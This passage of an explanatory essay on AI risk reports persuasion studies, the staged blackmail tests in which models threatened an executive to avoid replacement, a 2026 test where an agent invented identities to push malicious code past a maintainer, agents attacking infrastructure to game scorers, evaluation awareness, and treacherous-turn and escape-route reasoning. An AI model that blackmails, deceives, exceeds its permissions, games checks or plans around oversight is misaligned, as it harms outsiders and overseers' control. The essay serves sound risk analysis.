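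The eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or nearly 4 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden argument had a detectable effect, but it was only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

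One reason for the weak result was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the group, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it relates to jobs and money, so they expected it to come up often. When it didn't, they added a daily news story and suggested questions about the economy to everyone's home screen. They estimate that reaching as many people without those additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

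Even among people who received at least one of these messages, the estimated change was only about a fifth of that from the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received the argument more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views did not change more. A passing remark is presumably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised the subject, it wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

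The participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the unmodified version, and they were slightly less willing to go on using it. The differences were between 0.1 and 0.15 points on a five-point scale. No single user could have been sure of differences this small, but a company whose chatbot pushed users harder would risk losing customers.

These results suggest that an AI would have difficulty winning public support for its release. It would have to raise the subject often enough to have an effect, and most people rarely talk to chatbots about politics. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

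The results are much less reassuring about a trusted adviser. The hospital managers in the earlier example ask their AI about staffing every day, so an AI trying to influence staffing would have a chance to do so every day. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that resembles this case. In the third week, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced account of social media and others a favourable one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.03 for the eight weeks of hidden argument. More than half of the 0.17 shift remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the two topics differ, but slanted information evidently can change opinions when people have come for information on that subject.

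Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch hidden persuasion, because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. An auditor who read 100 random conversations with the version of the chatbot that had the hidden instruction would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one in which it brought up basic income. This kind of audit works against a company that wants to shift the opinions of a whole country, but it would have a 99.9% chance of missing an AI that slanted only one conversation in 100,000 to influence a few particular people.

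### What a keeper faces that the volunteers did not

The participants in these two experiments gave an opinion or gave away part of a bonus they had just received. Neither choice broke a rule or could get them into trouble. An engineer who guards a confined AI would know that opening its connection could get her fired and endanger other people. She might have had training, she would know she was talking to an AI, and she could ask a colleague.

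Some of these differences may protect a keeper less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Practising against the AI did not help the debaters persuade other people, and the study did not test whether practice helps people resist persuasion. A keeper may also deal with the same AI for months, which would give it more chances to persuade her than a 14-minute conversation, though Velez and colleagues found that repetition added little in everyday use.

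An average change in opinion is also a poor measure of whether an AI could persuade someone to release it. If an AI's arguments won over one keeper in a hundred and left the rest unmoved, a survey of all hundred would show a change of only 1 percentage point, but that one keeper might be all the AI needed. Conversely, if an AI moved every keeper from 5 to 18 on a 100-point scale of willingness to release it, the average change would be as large as in the experiments, but none of the keepers would release it.

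Hackenburg and colleagues include auditors of AI systems among the people a misaligned AI might try to influence, but their experiments did not involve any auditors. A direct test would give trained staff a rule, reward them for following it and count how many broke it. Until someone runs such a test, the experiments show that current AI is very good at changing minds in text, but not how well it could persuade people to release it from confinement.

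### Blackmail in a fictional company

An AI that can influence people may not try to. Researchers use staged tests to see whether it chooses to threaten or lie when doing so would help it.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

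The set-up was highly artificial. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its position, and real inboxes seldom contain both a threat and the means of countering it. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The percentages show that the models' training had not ruled out blackmail, but they don't predict how often an AI office assistant would resort to it.

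The artificial scenario may also have made the models behave better than they otherwise would. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

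Later models do much better on this test. Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had used blackmail in it. Better training probably explains some of the improvement. But the scenario has been famous since the summer of 2025, and the training data of newer models may include descriptions of it.

Newer Claude models are also more inclined to treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, collects Anthropic's own figures on this. Signs inside the model suggested that it was treating an audit as a test, and letting that affect a choice, in 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much,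 so a perfect score on a staged test is hard to interpret.

The blackmail case is relevant to the first of manipulation's three roles, getting the AI out of confinement, because the target had authority over the AI. It is a weak test even of that role, since the model was trying to keep its place, not to gain freedom, and the executive was fictional, so nobody could find out whether the threat would have worked. Blackmail also takes less skill than persuasion, because an AI that holds a damaging secret does not need to argue well. An employer can reduce the risk of blackmail by keeping the AI away from staff's private messages, but this does not protect against persuasion.

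### The maintainer who refused

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an AI put pressure on a real person during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The exercise required an agent to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

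In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

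AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution, for several reasons:

- It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them escaped a sandbox.
- It had switched off the filters that would normally block hacking.
- It had misconfigured some of the tasks, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond them.
- It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people.
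- It could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional exercise.

The misconfigured tasks do not fully explain the agent's behavior, because in some runs it acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told it to deceive. AISI attributes the deception to the persistent pursuit of a difficult goal and says it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

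Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of these actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and some were aimed at computers, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model manipulates people. Deceiving people was rare in the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month.

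Anthropic responded mildly at first, saying that the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about safe testing, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it was calling the invented identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

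The agent already had internet access and sought someone else's approval to extend its reach, so the case mainly concerns manipulation as a source of power for an AI that is already free to act. It is also the closest these studies come to an attempt to manipulate a keeper, because the maintainer's job included deciding what to let in, and the agent tried to get something harmful accepted. None of the participants in the persuasion experiments had a comparable duty.

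One refusal is very little evidence about how often such pressure would work, since even a method that works half the time will often fail on a single attempt. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. The maintainer also had an advantage that many people overseeing AI systems lack, because the agent had to submit its code for inspection. A manager who reads only an AI's summary of a decision, for example, has much less to examine.

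### Replaying the attack

Anthropic and AISI each published a follow-up on 23 October. AISI's team wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it mistook the maintainer for a simulated person. If so, better information should have prevented the attack.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation as a simulation with no connection to the internet. They restarted the model shortly before the attack and edited its notes on its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 clarifications which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 went on with the attack in 25 out of 25 runs.

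With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it resume the task from the same point, it attacked. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed some version of this gap between answer and action; Claude Opus 5.5 did not. A company that vets a model by asking what it would do could therefore get an honest-sounding answer that poorly predicts the model's behaviour in the middle of a long task.

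Prohibiting the attack outright worked much better than only giving the model information. When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. AISI's original exercise contained no such instruction, so adding one might well have spared the maintainer. But the instruction would not have been a dependable safeguard, and someone has to think of each prohibition in advance.

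Järviniemi and colleagues describe the cause as motivated reasoning, much as Anthropic did after its own incidents. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

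They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. As in the real incident, the target was somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave in runs where it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
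| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

Manipulating a person was only one part of the attacks the test measured. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, created a false identity in 27% of runs and influenced a simulated human reviewer in about 6%. It often ran out of working memory before the end, so longer tests might have produced higher rates.

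GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might succeed. Greater capability may explain why the attack rate rises from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Among Claude models, the rate fell sharply after Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the drop, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models' explanation that the attack was out of bounds does not settle the question, because a model that recognised the test and wanted to pass would say the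 same.

The very low figures give limited assurance about other kinds of exercise. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had a rate of about 30% in Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, which differed from the other scenarios in many ways.

By contrast, the 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra may overstate what it would do to a real person. In 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt. Even so, its instructions put the targets off limits whether or not they were real. In July, Mythos 5 had insisted that its targets were simulated when they were real, so AISI recommends taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation.

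After the July incident, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more events in October 2026. Agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation (a test of whether models act as intended) probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but reached no private data. As in July, the agents were being tested, and most public evidence of AI agents deceiving outsiders on their own initiative still comes from tests.

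A model's motivated reasoning can mislead its keepers as well as outsiders. A monitor that reads Mythos 5's reasoning finds a confident explanation of why the target is simulated and may let the attack proceed. If the model is not trying to deceive the monitor, this is not manipulation in the sense of getting people to serve one's ends. But the keeper still ends up with the same false belief, and training staff to recognise lies would not help them notice the error. They would have to check the facts independently of the model, as the maintainer did by examining the code.

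## Hostile motives and when an AI would act on them

To finish a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer. Nothing suggests that it wished the maintainer harm, but many people would still call its behaviour hostile. They would also call an AI hostile if it hated people or carried out a terrorist's orders, although these systems would need very different amounts of freedom to do damage.

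### Four motives that people call hostile

If a water company let an AI run its pumps and valves, any of four motives could lead the AI to cut off a hospital's water.

| Motive | Why the AI cuts off the hospital | Freedom it needs from its keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | It wants the patients to suffer | A great deal, because almost any keeper would stop it |
| Conflicting goal | It wants to use as little electricity as possible for as long as it runs, and pumping water to the hospital uses a lot | A great deal, because it has to keep engineers from restoring the supply or changing its goal |
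| Overreach | It has to repair a leak by midnight, so it closes a valve that it has orders to leave open | Little, because it already controls the valves and needs only a few unsupervised minutes |
| Obedience | A saboteur in the control room orders it to | None, if the saboteur is its keeper |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls that copy. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio thought that the fastest route to a catastrophic AI would be for someone to build one with the explicit goal of destruction, and that one or a few such people would be enough.

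Bengio treats harm that nobody intended as a separate problem. An armed force might build an AI for cyberwar, and the AI might adopt a subgoal that its makers never considered. He compares such systems to corporations. Society wants corporations to provide useful things but instructs them to maximise profit within the law. A company that pollutes and pays the fine is overreaching, but if it lobbies to abolish the fine, it has begun to weaken its regulators, which is closer to a conflicting goal. An AI could likewise move from overreach to a lasting conflict if its task had no natural end.

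Malice and conflicting goals clearly lead to hostile action against an AI's makers or overseers. Overreach also leads to it when the AI knows that its overseers would object. An AI that obeys a murderous overseer is only a tool, so preventing the harm it does depends on controlling the overseer.

### Why many goals could lead an AI to seek freedom

According to the argument known as instrumental convergence, even an AI without malice could come into conflict with people, because some means are useful for almost any end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are also useful for most purposes. People own most of the money and computing power and can switch the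 machine off, so an AI that plans well has a reason to escape their control, whatever its ultimate goal.

One objection is that the argument works best for an AI that pursues its goal without limit. Suppose an AI has a 97% chance of arranging a complicated trip with the tools it is allowed to use, and could raise this to 99% by taking over other people's computers. It would take them over if it cared only about success, but not if it were also somewhat reluctant to break rules and considered a breach as bad as a ten-point drop in its chance of success, since it would be breaking the rules for a two-point gain.

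But the same reluctance would not hold the AI back if the permitted tools gave it no chance and breaking the rules gave it a 40% chance. Limited goals therefore protect people much better when the task can be done within the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had mostly begun cheating on tasks they could not solve honestly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, described another case from OpenAI's report in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An agent whose biology task needed a missing or broken tool also got out of its containment and cheated. Cotra's team found no particular evidence that the hacking theme of the July tests had made the agents misbehave, but they could not test this because OpenAI had locked the main model away.

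Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that would take over the world's computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. AI helped to prove it in November 2026 without taking over the world's computers. The calculation would lead us to expect this when a problem can be solved with the computers at hand, so it tells us little about what a machine would do if it were failing to solve the problem.

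Another objection is that training may give a model only habits rather than goals. Such habits would look purposeful in familiar situations but accomplish nothing in new ones. Patel compared this to a smoker who keeps stepping outside for a cigarette. Cotra thinks the July agents had both habits and the ability to plan. According to OpenAI's report, training had in some cases rewarded agents for attacking the infrastructure around them or trying to leave their sandboxes. It had never rewarded anything like the whole attack on Hugging Face, so the agents must have worked that out for themselves.

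They also kept trying in a test, where success no longer earned them the rewards used to train them. Cotra finds this unsurprising, because a model that stopped trying outside training would be useless and its developer would retrain it. This behavior is good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue an aim flexibly for days. It does not show that they have aims of their own that persist between tasks, which a lasting conflict with people would require.

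A model's tendency to break rules also seems to depend on how its developer trained it. UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, but that cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. It concluded that training methods, including training meant to make models behave well, have a large effect. Russell and his collaborators have proposed weakening a machine's reason to resist shutdown by making it unsure what people want and having it assume that they know better. Such a machine should accept being switched off. This approach would not have restrained the July agents, who had no doubt about what their instructions allowed.

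### The treacherous turn

An AI that did have a lasting goal that conflicted with people's interests might not act on it at once. In Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn, as *Treacherous Turn* summarises it, such an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once nobody can stop it. A weak AI gets more from trading and working with others than it could take by force, and people could shut it down or change its goals if it seemed unfriendly. Neither reason to cooperate applies once the AI is strong enough.

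If Bostrom is right, years of good service from an AI would reassure us as little as a passed test from a model that can tell when it is being tested. The idea is also hard to test, because an AI that has never betrayed anyone might be loyal or might just be waiting for a chance to betray people.

Sotala accepts that an AI would choose its moment but doubts that it would always wait for near-certain victory. If an AI had rivals, its chances might get worse the longer it prepared, because another AI could act first. It would then do best to act when its overall chance of success was highest, even if that chance was slim.

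Suppose an AI would succeed with probability 0.2 if it acted now and 0.35 if it waited a year. With no rival, it would wait. But if there is a 0.5 probability that a rival acts during that year and ends its chance, waiting gives it only a 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 probability of success. That is less than 0.2, so it acts now.

The choice depends heavily on how likely the rival is to act first. Waiting is still better if that probability is below about 43%. The choice also depends on whether the AI could still succeed after its rival had acted. If it kept a 10% chance of success even then, waiting would be worth 0.225, so it would wait. An AI would face the same calculation if the rival were its own developer, with an even chance of replacing it within the year.

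These calculations leave out what the AI would get by continuing to cooperate. Suppose cooperation would give it 30% of what it wants, and a failed attempt would give it nothing. An AI that valued each extra percent equally would not give up that 30% for a 20% chance of getting everything, but it would take the chance if cooperation offered only 5%. Fighting also tends to destroy things that both sides value, which is why most human conflicts don't end in war. An AI with modest goals and good prospects might therefore never turn on people, while one with ambitious goals and nothing to lose might do so when it was still very weak.

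Sotala adds that an AI might only want to act more independently and be able to stop a stronger AI from taking over the world. It could attempt that with far less power than it would need to take over itself, so it might act sooner.

### Why weak attempts might come first

An AI that acts when its chance of success is 0.2 will usually fail. If several AIs are under this kind of pressure, people may see weak, failed attempts before a strong one. In Bostrom's original version, people get no such warning, because the AI acts only when it expects to win.

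A failed attempt could still be terrible. Sotala mentions an AI that acts too early and causes hundreds of millions of deaths. He also suggests that a catastrophe on that scale could disrupt institutions and make long-term planning harder, so the next AI project to go wrong could do even more damage.

Smaller failures would help only if people recognised them and responded. Even then, the AIs that failed early would be the impatient ones and those with poor prospects. If developers removed only these, the remaining systems might include patient ones that had given nobody reason to suspect them.

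The July attack raises a further doubt about Sotala's argument, which depends on rivalry, because those agents mostly helped one another. Patel suggested that a thousand copies of a model with similar instructions are effectively "one guy", so if one joins a conspiracy, the rest probably will too. Cotra noted that some copies refused to sacrifice their own task when the benefit to the others was small, but copies that share an aim have little reason to fear that another copy will act first. Early failures therefore seem more likely in a world with many competing AIs than in one where a single model does most of the work.

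### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about motive

Overreach fits the 2026 incidents much better than the other motives. Nobody found signs of malice. Obedience explains why the models were hacking, since the testers had told them to, but it doesn't explain why they attacked people and organisations outside the exercise.

The best evidence about the July agents comes from Wijk and colleagues, who had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

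| Reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the automatic scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or it was their share of it | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
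| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but only a very large error would overturn the main result, that almost all the agents were trying to get a better score.

The agents treated rules inconsistently during the attack on a real company. One agent knew the attack was out of bounds but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". One refused to take part. Another considered emailing a researcher, one of the company's users, to ask for access to some data, and checked with the group first. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied, but both continued to take part in the attack.

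In about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered telling a person what was happening, and none did. Some thought reporting it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own four incidents. It found no evidence that Claude had "goals beyond the assigned task", had coordinated with other agents or had tried to evade oversight. In one incident, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account and looked for money to pay for one. When that failed, it found a way to manage without a number. It sought money for a single step of its task, whereas an AI with a lasting goal would have had reason to keep looking.

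The reassuring interpretation is that these systems have no aim against people. They pursue whatever task they have, sometimes recklessly, and their aim ends when the task does. Such an AI has no reason to pretend to be friendly for years, so a treacherous turn is unlikely. Better tasks and training should also help. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack a computer.

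The worrying interpretation is that the agents gained freedom and power without a hostile motive, because they wanted a better test score. Cotra sees signs of instrumental convergence, because the agents worked hard to improve their internet access and often described it as a capability that might be generally useful, without a specific plan for it. She also points to how long their projects lasted. A year earlier, a typical cheat took minutes. The most ambitious examples in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* took hours and involved one agent, whereas the July projects lasted days and might have continued for weeks.

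Cotra finds the agents' lack of interest in people the most comforting part of the incident, but thinks it was probably fragile. She thinks the agents would probably have tried just as hard to deceive people if they had read that people, not an automatic scorer, would check their work.

Nobody can test that prediction on the main model, but the pressure on the software maintainer gives it some support. In that incident a person did stand between a model and its task, and the model tried to deceive them. That model came from a different company and worked alone, so the behaviour does not seem to depend on one developer's training or on agents encouraging one another. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit it might have caused harm when told no outside observer would see its answer. What the model disclosed therefore depended on who it thought was watching, though that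 is a long way from a plan to wait for power.

The reassuring interpretation seems right about these systems' motives. It is less reassuring about what they might do, because an attack on a company's servers does the same damage whether its aim is to take over the world or to pass a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also gives a reason not to treat the problem as limited to tests: people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised.

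An aim can also continue after the agent that had it stops running. In July, agents that were running out of their allowance passed on what they had learned, and one of the main organisers had inherited its project from an agent with the same task and a smaller allowance. Cotra thinks that if the group had been able to launch its own agents, it would probably have set some to work on finding better ways to cheat. Those agents would have had no test to submit, so their instructions would not have included a point at which to stop.

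## The argument from many routes, premise by premise

A hostile AI would also need freedom and power, and people would have to fail to stop it. Together these conditions make up an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe:

1. Some AI has a motive that would lead it to cause a catastrophe if it could.
2. That AI gains freedom to act by at least one route: it escapes, people release it, or it gains effective control while still confined.
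3. It already has enough power to cause a catastrophe, or it gains that power.
4. Nobody stops it in time.
5. Therefore, the AI causes a catastrophe.

All four premises must hold for the conclusion to follow, but a single route is enough to satisfy the second premise. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, the chance that several conditions all hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, and the chance that at least one of them holds can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one.

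The same AI, or a group of AIs working together, has to satisfy every premise. If a hostile AI never leaves a sealed laboratory and a different, harmless AI runs half the world's ports, neither causes a catastrophe.

The routes Sotala lists make the second premise more likely, and the sources of power in a similar list do the same for the third. But the argument also requires that the AI has a reason to attack and that people fail to stop it, however many ways it has to become free.

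### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured the chance of each route, but suppose, for illustration, that a hostile AI has a 0.1 chance of escaping, a 0.2 chance that people release it and a 0.1 chance of gaining effective control. If the routes are independent, all three fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The AI therefore has a 1 − 0.648 = 0.352 chance of becoming free by at least one route.

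Suppose also that an AI has a 0.2 chance of having such a motive, that a free AI has a 0.2 chance of getting enough power, and that people then fail to stop it half the time. The product of these three figures is 0.02, so the chance of a catastrophe is 0.352 × 0.02, or about 0.7%.

If developers made escape impossible, the chance of an AI becoming free would fall to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall by only a fifth, to 0.56%. Halving the chance of hostile motives would halve the chance of a catastrophe, because an AI needs a motive whichever route it takes.

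The routes are probably not independent. A company with weak security might also release its models too early and follow their advice without checking it. In the extreme case, an AI could escape or gain effective control only where people would have released it anyway. Its chance of becoming free would then be 0.2, the chance of the most likely route.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe if the routes are independent | Chance if they open only in the same circumstances |
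|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70% | 0.40% |
| Escape becomes impossible | 0.56% | 0.40% |
| Release becomes impossible | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| Effective control becomes impossible | 0.56% | 0.40% |
| Hostile motives become half as likely | 0.35% | 0.20% |

At the opposite extreme, no two routes are ever open together. Their chances then add up to 0.4, which makes the chance of a catastrophe 0.8%. So the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.4% and 0.8%, however the routes depend on one another.

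### How manipulation links the premises

Dependence between the premises can matter more than dependence between the routes, and skill at manipulation creates both kinds.

Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that the AI is a skilled manipulator, and that no route works without this skill. For each route to have the same average chance as before, a skilled AI must have a 0.4 chance of escape, 0.8 of release and 0.4 of effective control. For a skilled AI, at least one route then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.928. The overall chance of freedom is therefore 0.25 × 0.928 = 0.232, which is lower than the 0.352 for independent routes.

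Now suppose that a skilled manipulator has a 0.5 chance of gaining enough power and an unskilled AI has a 0.1 chance. The average is still 0.2, but only skilled AIs become free in this example, so the chance that applies is 0.5. The chance of a catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.232 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.2%. The link between freedom and power raised the total by more than the link between the routes lowered it.

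One safeguard could then reduce the risk on every route. For example, a company might require important decisions to be approved by people who have had no contact with the AI and have their own sources of information. If this halved the chance that manipulation works at all, it would halve the total risk, from 1.16% to about 0.6%. Making escape impossible would lower the total only to 1.10%.

The example exaggerates the link, because some routes need no manipulation. A safeguard against manipulation would not have stopped the agents that left their test environments in 2026 through technical weaknesses or open connections, or kept companies from publishing weights to compete.

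### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Engineers use fault trees to analyse possible accidents, for example at nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts with the accident and works back through the events that could cause it. An "and" connects events that must all happen, and an "or" connects alternatives. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents such a tree for a superintelligence that emerges when an AI repeatedly improves itself.

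Six conditions must all hold in their model: such a superintelligence is possible, somebody builds the AI that starts the process, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting.

The routes to freedom belong to the third condition. Containment of a superintelligence fails if the AI escapes, for example by persuading its gatekeepers, or if its developers never contained it. They might lack the means, think containment useless, or want the AI to dominate the world. Escape and one kind of voluntary release are therefore alternatives in the tree, much as they are in Sotala's work. The tree has no separate branch for an AI adviser that is effectively in control. Under Barrett and Baum's definition, such an AI would be uncontained if its advice brought it world domination, but an analyst working through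 the tree could easily miss this case.

Containment in this model also includes limits on self-improvement, and the paper is inconsistent about how the two safeguards combine. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either safeguard fails, but later that the AI gains its advantage only if both fail. If each safeguard independently had a 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 75% of the time on the first reading and 25% on the second. The second reading makes more sense, because if the limits on self-improvement hold, there is no superintelligence to contain.

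The model covers only part of the danger that Sotala described. It requires self-improvement and a decisive strategic advantage, so only one of Sotala's four example scenarios, the classic takeover, fits it. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Even without numbers, the tree helps to match safeguards to failures. For example, better confinement makes escape less likely but doesn't help if a developer chooses not to use it. Barrett and Baum suggest addressing that problem with review boards that could require containment.

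### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He assigned six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true.

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, how likely the same premises were to be true. Carlsmith published their median estimates from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

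| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Building such AI so that it would not seek power against people's wishes is much harder than building AI that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
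| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | About 5% | About 0.2% |

Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which an AI leaves testing and gains influence in the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. Voluntary release and effective control therefore both count, and his argument would hardly change if no AI ever escaped. An escape, which he calls "unintentional deployment", can fall outside his premises, because an AI might break out even though nobody would have wanted to deploy it. Partly for this reason, he treats the 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

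Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. His optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the same premises for the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he then revised to 4%.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the chance of more than $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives about 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. They disagree about what would happen next, because the superforecasters thought it very unlikely that the damage would grow until people permanently lost power. In the general argument, the main disagreement is therefore over whether people would stop a hostile AI in time.

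Progress in AI since then does little to settle this. The first two premises look close to certain in late 2026, because AI can out-persuade champion debaters, agents pursue plans for days, and companies compete to sell them. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged would raise Carlsmith's original result to about 10% and the superforecasters' to about 0.3%.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also thinks the last premise is largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill is less relevant.

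### Can a long chain make any risk look small?

If ten premises each have an 80% chance of being true, their probabilities multiply to about 11%. Someone who underestimates each by ten percentage points gets less than 3%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his own estimate. People may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge the next one. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. And the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false.

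The superforecasters' answers may contain this error. Their median estimate for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Some of the gap could have another cause, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of people's overall estimates.

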